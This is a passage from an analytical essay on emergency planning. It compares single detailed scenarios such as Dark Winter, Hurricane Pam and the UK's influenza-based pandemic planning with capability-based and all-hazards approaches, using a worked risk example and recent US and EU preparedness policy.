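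Nobody could be sure which rate was right. *Scientific American* noted that every model had to use data from Africa before 1977, and that the virus might behave quite differently in modern cities where few people had been vaccinated recently. A severe rate is defensible in a drill, and the organisers' page says that the modelling inputs were fictional. It is much harder to defend as a reason to vaccinate millions of people, because it is then being used as a forecast. The magazine also reported that the government's vaccination plan came partly from mock scenarios and models, and it called Dark Winter the gravest of the outbreak scenarios.

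### The vaccination programme

The White House announced its smallpox vaccination plan on December 13, 2002. *Smallpox Vaccination*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives the targets as 500,000 volunteer health workers in 30 days, followed by up to 10 million more health and emergency workers. Only one state began vaccinating on the official starting date, January 24, 2003.

The National Academies give the first two counts below. The third comes from the GAO report and the last from PBS (2003).

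| Date in 2003 | Civilians vaccinated so far |
|---|---|
| February 13 | About 1,000 |
| March 14 | Nearly 22,000 |
| April 4 | About 30,000, or 6% of the first target |
| August | About 38,000, or 8% of the first target |

The armed forces, which also had a target of 500,000, vaccinated more than 450,000 people by August. Both groups faced the same threat and received the same kind of vaccine, but the civilians were volunteers. The Institute of Medicine found that health workers weighed a known and considerable risk from the vaccine against a benefit that nobody could estimate while there was no smallpox. Interest fell further after reports of heart problems, and Relias Media's *IOM* says the programme had almost ended within six months.

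The timing suggests that Dark Winter was not the main cause of the programme. According to Relias Media's *Wise or ill-advised?*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) originally recommended vaccinating only about 15,000 people in response teams. The CDC proposed its first plan in late 2001 and early 2002, after the exercise and the anthrax letters of October 2001. The administration thought this inadequate and settled on a much larger number later in 2002, as war with Iraq approached. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) observes that the build-up to the war, and later the declared end of major combat, seemed to affect the programme.

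Dark Winter may have helped to focus officials on smallpox. The anthrax letters showed that somebody was willing to use a biological weapon, and the coming war gave the government a reason to expect another attack. All three encouraged the programme within the same 18 months, so nobody can say how large it would have been without the exercise.

No smallpox attack followed. That doesn't prove the government chose the wrong scenario, but the narrowness of its preparation is easier to criticise. SARS, a new and deadly coronavirus disease, was spreading between countries during the same months. Smallpox vaccine is useless against a coronavirus, whereas staff who can trace contacts and isolate patients help with both diseases. Brian Strom, who chaired the Institute of Medicine's committee on the programme, told reporters that the focus should shift from vaccination "toward preparedness in general".

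His committee also complained that the CDC had still not defined smallpox preparedness, which makes it hard to say whether the low turnout was a failure. The 38,000 civilians were a small fraction of the number the White House wanted but more than twice the number the CDC had originally recommended.

### Fifteen scenarios and a hurricane

According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), President Bush issued two directives on emergency preparedness in 2003, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to help fire, police and health services get equipment and training for every kind of hazard, whether natural, accidental or terrorist. The department's planners wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios, each an example of a catastrophe that state and local agencies should be able to handle. They then listed the tasks each scenario would require and worked out the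 capabilities an agency would need to perform them.

This method derives general capabilities from detailed stories. A capability looks valuable if it appears in many of them, so the result depends on which stories are chosen. Most of the fifteen stories described terrorist attacks, but the others included a major hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic.

Grants also focused on terrorism preparedness. GAO (2005) found that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism, although the directives called for an all-hazards approach. GAO also concluded that most of the capabilities would be useful in any emergency, and that only preventing attacks required unique ones. The report came out on August 10, 2005, less than three weeks before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

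Before September 2001, according to a 2006 GAO report, the federal government's role was mostly limited to providing resources before large disasters and help afterwards. Its financial support for state and local preparedness then "grew enormously", and GAO noted that agencies could apply the terrorism grants to other hazards. Fear of terrorism may therefore have brought in money that the threat of hurricanes never had. The spending figures don't quite show that planners' preoccupation with terrorists left the city defenceless. To blame the scenarios for the flood, a critic would have to show that the same billions would otherwise have gone to flood defences, evacuation or rescue.

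GAO's more serious finding was that the department had not yet applied the principles of risk-based management. If the department had compared the likely damage from storms and attacks, it might still have spent most of the money on terrorism, but it would have had a reason for doing so.

### Hurricane Pam

New Orleans also had a detailed scenario. After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998, local emergency planners asked for federal money for an exercise simulating a direct hit by a slow-moving storm. They waited five years for the money, and the exercise, called Hurricane Pam, took place in July 2004.

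Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes an exercise based on a hypothetical Category 3 storm with 120-mile-an-hour winds and up to 20 inches of rain. In the scenario, the storm surge rose over the levees, the banks that protect the city. More than a million people left, the storm destroyed at least 500,000 buildings, and about 60,000 people died. The exercise produced an action plan that included opening 1,000 shelters.

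Thirteen months later, Katrina flooded the city. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) puts the deaths at more than 1,500, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Here's What We Need to Do to Prevent Another Pandemic From Devastating the Vulnerable* (2021) puts them at more than 1,800. Pam's projected death toll, the most important number in its forecast, was therefore more than 30 times too high. The exercise was still a good test of the city's plans, because it raised the problems of flooding, rescue and shelter that Katrina later caused.

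The storm drill would have been a better test if the organisers had kept the original design. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins says the states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke through the levees. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then reduced the funding, so the states left out the evacuation and chose a weaker storm. In Katrina, the levees broke and tens of thousands of people were still in New Orleans. The organisers had also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and Collins said that as a result they produced no further planning documents before the city needed them.

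State and local officials replied that using ideas from Pam during the real storm had reduced the harm. They may be right, since nobody knows how many people would have died otherwise. But the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Pam and other exercises had warned officials at every level, and that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling the gaps in federal funding. A House committee wrote that "lessons thought to be learned were somehow not implemented".

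At the U.S. Senate hearing on Pam, the committee concluded that if the country could not manage "a predicted, known, and trackable event" such as a hurricane, it should doubt its readiness for a terrorist attack that came without warning. This seems right about emergency response, for the reasons Schneier gave.

In 2011 the Obama administration replaced the 2003 directive on preparedness. The new directive called for a set of core capabilities to meet the gravest risks, including natural disasters and pandemics as well as terrorism. This made planners less dependent on fifteen particular scenarios. It would not have solved the problem with the Pam exercise, where officials had a suitable scenario but too little money or time to finish the work.

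### Britain's two diseases

British planners had fewer scenarios for disease. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19 that she chairs, concluded that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". For each type of emergency, the government wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version to use for planning. It had two for new human diseases:

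| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in the UK, over a thousand times the 2019 figure for a disease other than influenza. The two scenarios mixed up the kind of virus with the size of the outbreak. They assumed that influenza could become a pandemic but any other disease would stay small, so neither covered a different virus that spread as widely as influenza.

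The smaller scenario was based on SARS, which caused about 8,100 known cases worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that an outbreak like this was probable, but that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health used only the part of this advice that it could quantify. Read sensibly, the advice meant that the probability of a larger outbreak was unknown, but the risk assessment in effect treated it as zero.

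The influenza figure had a different problem. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, he was told in a briefing that the chance of a pandemic in any year was 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% is the probability of any influenza pandemic, mild or severe, but the 750,000 deaths are for a very severe one.

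By Hallett's approximate figures, the pandemic that began in 1918 killed 228,000 people in Britain, the one that began in 1957 killed 5,000, and the one that began in 1968 killed 37,500. Averaged over the century, those three pandemics caused about 2,700 deaths a year, but a minister who multiplied the numbers in the briefing would expect an average of 22,500. Population growth since then explains only a small part of the gap. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, had already warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

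### What the influenza plan assumed

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die, which in a population of 67 million means 837,500 deaths. Officials believed they could adapt the plan to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The strategy itself called for plans suited to many scenarios, not just the worst case.

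The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 offered little that could be adapted to a different disease. It said that stopping a new virus from spreading would almost certainly be impossible, and was designed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The scenario for other new diseases assumed that health workers would control the outbreak by tracing patients' contacts. But that scenario involved only about 2,000 cases, so nobody had prepared to trace contacts for millions.

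Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been the minister responsible for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed with him, and England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Christopher Whitty, said he "half" agreed. Their argument is hard to dismiss, because if planners had written a coronavirus scenario with the same assumption, they would still have prepared to cope with deaths.

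According to the 2019 risk assessment, the worst case left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was difficult to predict. That is a reasonable way to estimate how bad an outbreak could get if nobody intervened, but planners seem to have then treated the simplification as a fact about pandemics.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments, defended the use of so few scenarios. She said no government could plan for everything, her unit lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios, and the aim was to identify capabilities and adapt them quickly. Some departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe nobody could have foreseen.

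Hallett accepts that it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale, but she denies that such a disease was unforeseeable, and the evidence favours her. SARS and MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) put both on its list of urgent research priorities in 2017, and the next year it added "Disease X", meaning a dangerous infection nobody had yet discovered. A witness told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. He said this in 2023, with the benefit of hindsight, but the WHO's lists predate the pandemic.

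### Old lessons

British officials began practising for coronaviruses in June 2003, after the first British case of SARS, with an exercise called Shipshape. It drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, border health checks and spare hospital capacity. One lesson from an exercise in Northern Ireland that December was that planners should talk more about preventing the first spread of a virus. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, a rapid test or an effective treatment.

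The government held two more exercises in 2016: Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, and Cygnus, on a severe influenza pandemic. One group of officials had now worked through a MERS scenario, but three years later the risk assessment that other officials planned from still allowed for only 200 deaths from a new disease other than influenza.

Cygnus is more revealing, because influenza was the threat the government took most seriously. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the work that followed was two years behind schedule by 2019. It then fell further behind when the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, which planned for another detailed scenario, a no-deal exit from the European Union that never happened.

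The risk assessments also gave false reassurance. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it several times but received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for SARS and MERS. She is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister in October 2013 that officials used the national risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but inconsistently to prevent them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014.

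Britain had too few disease scenarios, the larger one was wrong in important ways, and officials were slow to act on what they learned from their exercises. Adding a coronavirus pandemic to the 2019 assessment would have corrected the most obvious error. But if the government was two years late in applying lessons about influenza, it might well have been at least as late in preparing for a threat it considered less likely.

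### The new strategy and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of relying on single worst-case scenarios. She also recommended giving more attention to prevention, knock-on effects and vulnerable people. The 2022 risk assessment had already introduced more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases.

Hallett's advice on probability is less convincing. She agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's methods in 2021, that likelihood is hard to judge and should not be the main consideration in setting priorities. This would protect unlikely disasters from neglect, which matters given how planners treated larger SARS-like outbreaks. But planners who give likelihood little weight need another way to decide which of the many possible disasters deserve a scenario, and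 Hammond's complaint about capacity would apply even more strongly to a longer list. Hallett suggests looking at impact and existing capabilities, which narrows the choice but does not fully determine which scenarios to include.

The governments had replied to her report by January 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published her update on their responses. In response to her call for a national exercise at least every three years, the Scottish Government promised to join one that autumn. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes that exercise, Pegasus, as the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Over several weeks, every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners responded to a fictional outbreak.

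The disease was caused by an enterovirus, one of a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. This was a sensible choice, because participants could not simply reuse a plan for influenza or repeat their response to Covid-19. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* acknowledges that the scenario was based on a single disease, but says the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and ways of spreading. That may be true, though officials believed something similar about influenza in 2011. Another exercise with a different disease would test the claim better than more analysis of this one.

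In March 2026, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy, which it calls "outdated". The government says the new strategy will improve the country's capabilities by 2030 and prepare it for different scenarios. It doesn't set out how the country would respond to a pandemic or who would do what. This avoids tying the country to one disease, but somebody still has to write the operational plans, and the 2011 strategy also promised flexibility.

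Hallett wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months of completing it, and an action plan within six. Live participation in the first three phases of Pegasus ended in 2025. In January 2026, according to the House of Lords' *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a minister said that a final phase on recovery would be held in the summer and the full report published in the winter. The government can argue that the exercise isn't complete until the recovery phase ends, and it has already used early findings in the strategy. But on that schedule, the full lessons of the first three phases will be published about a year after those phases ended.

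## When does preparing for a broad category protect more than preparing for one scenario?

British officials had prepared only for influenza, believing that this would make the country ready for anything. All-hazards planning means building capacities that are useful in many kinds of emergency, such as spare hospital beds, radios that work in a power cut and staff who know how to run a shelter. No government can afford every such capacity, so planners need a way to choose among them.

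### From threats to capacities

The US Department of Defense took up one such method, capability-based planning, in its 2001 review of defence policy. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Davis (2002) explained how it could work. The aim is to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges and circumstances within a limited budget, so planners can't prepare for everything.

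For almost forty years, American planners built forces around one or two very demanding wars and assumed those forces could handle anything else. Davis calls this a trick that worked while the main enemy was the Soviet Union, which threatened the US on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s planners substituted wars against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed that both posed larger threats than seemed likely. They came to treat these examples as the wars they would have to fight.

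Davis's alternative comes down to five steps, which would also suit the invented country with the fragile food supply:

| Step | Military example | Food supply |
|---|---|---|
| List threats by name | Fifteen, from an invasion of South Korea to attacks on drug traffickers | Routes A, B and C |
| Find the important tasks they share | Seven, including halting an invading army quickly | Feeding people until the next harvest |
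| Break each task into capacities | Command and surveillance, transport, getting past air defences, attacking the army | Stores, transport, rationing, seed |
| Test them in varied conditions | Fast or slow enemy, large or small army | Roads open or blocked, fuel plentiful or scarce |
| Choose within a budget | Compare gains in effectiveness with costs | Compare reductions in risk with costs |

The fifteen threats are only names, such as "China attacks Taiwan", with no dates or troop numbers. Davis thinks such a list has little analytical use except to widen the planner's imagination. The second step makes the list manageable. The Secretary of Defense doesn't have to specify everything the forces must do, because they will do most of it, such as controlling the air, without being told. He can concentrate on a few demanding tasks that matter for many threats and need his attention.

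The third step is to specify what each capacity must achieve, but not how. A requirement to get past air defences, for instance, could be met by using stealth aircraft or long-range missiles, or by bombing the defences.

Testing then helps find the weakest capacity. In Davis's example, the goal is to halt an invading army within 100 km. He varied the army's speed and size, the number of aircraft and missiles available on the first day, how many vehicles each could destroy, and how long air defences kept the aircraft away. Only some combinations met the goal. If the air defences hold out for five days, an army that covers 35 km a day will advance 175 km before aircraft can attack it, however many are available.

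A food plan can have the same kind of hidden gap. Suppose the country has 60 days of grain in store, and in the worst case the next harvest is 150 days away. If its lorries can deliver only half the daily ration, people will go hungry while there is still grain in the warehouses, so the country should buy transport before it buys grain for the other 90 days.

Davis illustrates the last step with a scorecard that uses invented numbers. A package of small bombs would raise the forces' overall score from 5.0 to 6.2 for $50 million, and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters would do the same for $600 million. The score combines fighting ability with factors such as deterrence, so it depends on how much weight each is given. Davis knows of no rigorous way to set those weights and leaves them to the judgement of senior officials.

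Planners who prepare for a broad category can still think about particular enemies. Davis says people are wrong to contrast his method with "threat-based planning", since it starts from threats too. He rejects relying on one or a very few detailed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise blames the failings of earlier American defence analysis more on single scenarios than on the use of threats.

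### Which threats belong together?

A planner looking for shared tasks has to decide which threats to group. Lists of global catastrophic risks often sort them by cause, such as pandemics or nuclear war. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object that researchers tend to picture each risk as a single starting event with a definite path to extinction. They think focusing on catastrophes that could kill everyone at once is unhelpful and that considering only how to prevent hazards is too narrow. They would also study vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let a hazard do damage, and exposures, the people and systems in its path.

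*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) sorts scenarios by the critical system that fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. After an asteroid impact, for example, the atmosphere could carry dust around the world, and the food system would fail if people had no way to replace the lost harvests.

Categories can also follow the stages at which people could stop a disaster from causing human extinction. People could prevent the disaster, keep it from spreading worldwide, or make sure some of them survive it.

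| How planners draw the category | Example | Where it directs money |
|---|---|---|
| By cause | Volcanic eruptions | Monitoring volcanoes, evacuating people nearby |
| By effect | Harvests that fail for lack of sunlight | Food stores, crops that tolerate cold and shade |
| By vulnerability | Dependence on a single port for grain | A second port, more suppliers |
| By stage of defence | Disasters that have already spread worldwide | Keeping survivors alive |

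The best way to group threats depends on what people can change. Safety rules can prevent laboratory accidents, so it makes sense to group those by cause. Grouping by cause is less useful for large eruptions, because nobody can prevent them and evacuating a volcano's slopes doesn't help farmers on other continents whose crops are freezing.

Avin and colleagues suggest giving priority to factors that contribute to several catastrophes, and they hope to expose gaps in what researchers know. That priority is sensible, but counting scenarios isn't enough to find the most important factors. A factor in one likely catastrophe may matter more than a factor in five unlikely ones. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios, as it did when the minister's adviser split pandemics into three budget lines.

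### Food without sunlight

A large nuclear war, an enormous volcanic eruption and a big asteroid impact are very different events, but each could fill the upper atmosphere with soot, sulphur or dust and dim the sun for months or years. Crops might then fail in many countries at once, so a country that normally makes up for a bad harvest with imports might find nobody willing to sell.

If a government sorts threats only by cause, nobody may be responsible for this famine. Diplomats work on nuclear war, geologists on volcanoes and astronomers on asteroids, and all of them may assume that food is someone else's job. An official responsible for famine, whatever its cause, could plan food stores, rationing, hardier crops and agreements to keep trading, which would be useful after any of the three disasters. The official could also pool evidence from different disasters. Harvests failed in parts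 of Europe and North America the year after Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815, and what farmers and governments did then is relevant to nuclear war too.

The overlap is only partial, though. Astronomers might see an asteroid coming years ahead, a volcano may give weeks of warning, and a nuclear war could give only minutes. A country would still have its railways, ports and government after an eruption on another continent, but it might not after a nuclear war, so a plan to distribute grain by rail could work in the first case and fail in the second. The official should test the food plan against at least two causes, including the one that would do the most damage beyond crops. Methods of prevention hardly carry over at all, since measures such as arms control don't make eruptions less likely.

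A wider category is not always more useful. "Any failure of the food supply" is more probable than a loss of sunlight because it also includes crop diseases and long power cuts, but crops that grow in the shade would help with only a small part of that wider category.

### Comparing a specific measure with a general one

To value a measure, a planner can multiply the probability of each route to disaster by the share of those disasters the measure would stop, and add up the results:

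$$\text{risk removed} = p_1 e_1 + p_2 e_2 + \dots + p_n e_n + p_U e_U$$

Here p is the probability of a route, e is the share of it that the measure stops, and U stands for the unnamed routes. A specific measure has a large e for one route and zero for the rest, while a general measure usually has a smaller e for many routes. Adding the reductions works because the routes don't overlap and the measures don't make any other route more likely. For several independent risks that people may well not survive, the correct method is to multiply the probabilities of surviving each one.

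In the invented country, two measures cost the same. The specific one stops 80% of collapses by route A and no others. The general one stops 25% of collapses by every route. Suppose an official overestimates route A, perhaps because he has just read a vivid account of it, and forgets the unnamed routes:

| | True probabilities | The official's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Route B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
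| Route C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Unnamed routes | 0.5% | 0% |
| Any collapse | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Risk removed by the specific measure | 0.32 points | 0.80 points |
| Risk removed by the general measure | 0.50 points | 0.525 points |

The official buys the specific measure and removes 0.32 percentage points of risk when he could have removed 0.50. A reviewer who checked only his estimate of total risk would probably miss the mistake, because 2.1% is close to the true 2.0%.

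Overestimating route A is enough by itself to mislead him. Even if he had remembered the unnamed routes, the general measure would have seemed to remove only 0.65 points, which is less than 0.80. If his only mistake had been forgetting the unnamed routes, he would still have chosen correctly, because the general measure would have seemed to remove 0.375 points and the other measure 0.32. But forgetting them leaves him much less room for error in estimating route A. With every route on the list, he could have put route A as high as 0.72% and still chosen correctly, whereas without the unnamed routes any estimate above 0.50% leads him to the wrong choice.

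If the general measure stops the same share g of every route, and the specific one stops a share s of route A, the general measure is better when

$$g > s \times \frac{p_A}{P}$$

where P is the probability of a collapse by any route. Route A accounts for a fifth of the true risk, and 80% of a fifth is 16%. The general measure therefore wins only if it stops more than 16% of collapses. If route A accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, the general measure would have to stop more than 72%.

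The official should be as suspicious of the 25% as of his estimate for route A. Engineers may be able to test whether a measure stops route A, but they can't test it against routes that nobody has named. The general measure is still the better choice if it does nothing about those routes, since it removes 0.375 points, but not if it stops only 15% of collapses by each route, since it then removes 0.30 points. Enthusiasts for general preparation can easily overestimate how much it protects, and "ready for flu, ready for anything" was a claim of this kind.

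### Threats that need their own tools

General measures hardly touch some threats. Extra hospital beds don't make anyone immune to a virus, and stored grain doesn't change an asteroid's course.

Suppose route A is a pest that destroys stored grain, and the general measure is a set of grain stores. The stores would then stop none of the collapses by route A but still a quarter of the others, removing 0.40 points. That is more than the 0.32 points the specific measure removes. If the country can afford both, the specific measure will remove its full 0.32 points as well. In the original example it would add only 0.24, because the general measure has already stopped a quarter of the collapses by route A. If two specific measures look equally good on their own, a planner who has already paid for general preparations should choose the one for the threat that those preparations miss.

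Asteroid deflection is a good candidate for this reason. Astronomers can also find and track asteroids, so the probability of an impact is less uncertain than the probability of a war. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Deflecting a larger asteroid at short notice would be much harder, so the value of e is still uncertain.

Each vaccine protects against a single disease or a few related ones. A factory that can switch quickly from one vaccine to another might help against many viruses, including some not yet discovered, though it would not help in a famine. Planners can miss intermediate options like this if they think they must choose between preparing for one scenario and preparing for every possible hazard.

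### Can anyone test a general plan?

A broad category can also be too vague to work with. Davis concedes that serious planning needs concrete, particular scenarios, and that people think more creatively about a problem when it is real or looks real. He mentions that in 1990 General Colin Powell suggested planning for two generic wars, one in the east and one in the west. Les Aspin, who became Secretary of Defense in 1993, rejected the idea as too abstract.

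Davis recommends using many scenarios to set the requirements, without designing for any one of them. For example, a helicopter designer doesn't know where each customer will fly. But after considering a range of possible uses, the designer is more likely to make sure the aircraft can cope with mountains and with desert dust that wears away the blades.

He also wants planners to measure what forces can accomplish rather than what they own. One of his measures is how long commanders would need, after a usable warning, to set up an effective joint headquarters. The equivalent for food would be how many days the country could feed everyone without a harvest. An auditor can check that figure by counting grain and timing deliveries, whatever might cause the shortage, but a goal like "improve the resilience of the food system" includes no figure to check.

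Some official lists mix goals that are easier to test with goals that are harder to test. *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends planning by capability. The study names twelve priorities for 2040, including early warning, keeping essential services running, and "citizen empowerment". An auditor could time how quickly a warning reaches people, but would find it much harder to show that a government had failed to empower its citizens.

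Even a measurable capacity needs drills, and the officials who run a drill have to choose a specific scenario, including details such as which bridge is down and who is on leave. They can avoid preparing for only that scenario by changing it each time while keeping the same target.

### Two policies from March 2025

In March 2025, the US and the European Union took opposite positions on all-hazards planning within eight days of each other. On March 18, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which told officials to review American preparedness policies and move away from an all-hazards approach. The policies under review included the 2011 directive that had organised national preparedness around core capabilities. For critical infrastructure, the order called for a "risk-informed approach" instead.

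The order doesn't define either term, and the two are compatible. A government can consider every hazard and still spend most of its money where the risk is greatest, as capability-based planning recommends. In 2005, Congress's auditors wanted the government to do both when they criticised its terrorism grants.

The order also says that states, local governments and individuals should play a larger part in preparedness. *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), notes that the order only called for recommendations and did not itself shift any duties or costs.

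Trump issued the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) on June 23, 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026), about a year after its 90-day deadline. The strategy declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and adds that disasters keep costing taxpayers more. Rising costs are weak evidence against the approach, because they could also come from worse storms or more building in dangerous places.

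The order had also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and its users. Read literally, that phrase excludes accidents, which are neither natural nor malign. In June 2026, the strategy still described the register as something for the government to implement.

The strategy says officials should quantify risk using realistic assessments, not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This could help the official who overestimated route A. But it doesn't help with the unnamed routes, which are hard to quantify by definition, and it may encourage officials to leave them out, as British planners did with larger outbreaks of new diseases.

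In other respects the strategy is broader than its criticism of all-hazards planning suggests. It aims to ensure that no adversary or hazard can hold the country at risk. It calls for states to build stockpiles and employ professional emergency managers, and for companies to remove single points of failure. It also warns against preparing for a repeat of the latest disaster. The previous administration's *National Resilience Strategy* (White House, 2025) similarly called for systems that could withstand whatever natural or human-caused shocks the country might face.

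A bigger change may be in who provides the general capacity. Atlantic Council's *National preparedness starts at the state level* reports that the federal disaster workforce shrank over the previous year and that the government dismantled several bodies advising the Federal Emergency Management Agency. PR Newswire's *County Leaders Set Clear Disaster Resilience Agenda* reports that county leaders complained about delays and uncertainty in a federal grant that pays for planners and duty officers. These staff are a prime example of all-hazards capacity because they work on whatever emergency comes next.

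Some states are trying to replace what they may lose. Times Leader's *CAPITOL ROUNDUP* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania began organising a "surge workforce" of state employees who can move temporarily to disaster recovery. This is also general preparation, so all-hazards planning may continue in some states even if the federal government moves away from it. Poorer states may find this harder.

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (March 26, 2025) makes an all-hazards approach one of its three principles and promises to deal with threats "independently of their nature or origin". The Commission explains elsewhere that this means preparing for all types of hazards together instead of separately. The strategy describes European crisis management as mostly reactive and split among too many institutions.

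Much of the strategy starts from what must keep working, such as government, public safety and the economy, which is close to grouping threats by effect. The planned stockpiles would cover medical supplies, energy equipment and shelter, and perhaps food and water. But the Commission also promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats, and told its emergency centre to build scenarios. The European plan therefore includes much of the risk assessment that the American order asked for, and the American strategy keeps many general capacities.

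The strategy contains 30 key actions, but some only commit the Commission to consider acting, such as by assessing whether Europe needs a preparedness law with measurable long-term targets. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* reports that later guidance tells governments how to help people look after themselves for the first 72 hours of a crisis. This is a good general target because anyone can check a cupboard for three days of supplies without knowing what the crisis will be. Those supplies would do little in a year without a harvest. The guidance isn't binding, and neither is a recommendation that countries regularly test whether their civil protection contact points would keep working during a disaster. The Commission has also proposed an annual preparedness day from October 2027.

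European planners still focus on particular dangers. A conference marking the first anniversary of the EU's Preparedness Union Strategy focused on Russia's war against Ukraine and on wildfires, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks 1 year of its Preparedness Union Strategy* (2026). In September 2026 the Commission announced a group of 17 advisers, who will discuss general capacities such as shelter and communications as well as a possible European firefighting fleet. They will first meet in early November and make recommendations by spring 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wildfires force EU rethink on preparedness as firefighting fleet plan unveiled* (2026).

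A tool that works against only one hazard can easily be worth its price if that hazard is common. Firefighting aircraft would not help in a pandemic, but wildfires led to twelve requests for help through the EU's disaster system that summer, ten of them within Europe, and the EU sent 41 aircraft and 18 ground teams. For a hazard that common, the probability in the formula is close to one every year.

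## How do scenario planning methods guard against misleading detail?

Scenario planning means building several contrasting futures and testing decisions against each. Drills need specific scenarios, and so do officials checking whether a food plan will still work in thirty years. The method is meant to keep the benefits of a detailed story without leading anyone to believe it. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s, and many businesses and governments have copied it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* recommends it to managers as a way to correct overconfidence and tunnel vision.

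In the most common version, planners look for the uncertainties that matter most to a decision and are hardest to predict, and choose two. In the invented country with the fragile food supply, these might be whether other countries keep selling it grain and whether it has enough fuel. Two possibilities for each give four futures:

| | Fuel plentiful | Fuel scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporters keep selling** | Shops are full | Grain piles up at the port |
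| **Exporters stop selling** | The country lives on its own grain | Grain is short and hard to move |

The planners then write a story for each future, explaining how the country got there. They don't say how likely each future is, so that nobody can plan only for the most likely one. Finally, they test a decision against all four. A large grain store at the port would help if exporters stopped selling, but much less if fuel were also scarce. Several smaller stores around the country would be useful in three of the four futures.

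In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) say that three to five scenarios are usually enough, since more tend to confuse people. They say each scenario should be plausible, differ clearly from the others, bear on the decision, and challenge what planners already believe. Its details should also fit together. For example, a scenario in which a green party wins an election should include both the carbon taxes and the subsidies the party is expected to introduce. Wheatcroft and colleagues also see an advantage in asking outside experts to write the scenarios, because planners tend to choose futures they already know they can handle.

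Using four scenarios makes it harder for any one of them to dominate planners' thinking. But each is still a chain of specified events, and critics doubt that adding three more solves the problem of misleading detail.

### Do the stories narrow people's thinking?

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleague David Keith published the best-known criticism of scenarios in 2008, and Morgan repeats it in a later conference talk, *NEEDED*. He says that the more detail planners add to a storyline, the more probable it seems, and the harder it becomes to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome that are equally or more likely. Scenarios are meant to help people see the range of possible futures, but this effect would make people underestimate it.

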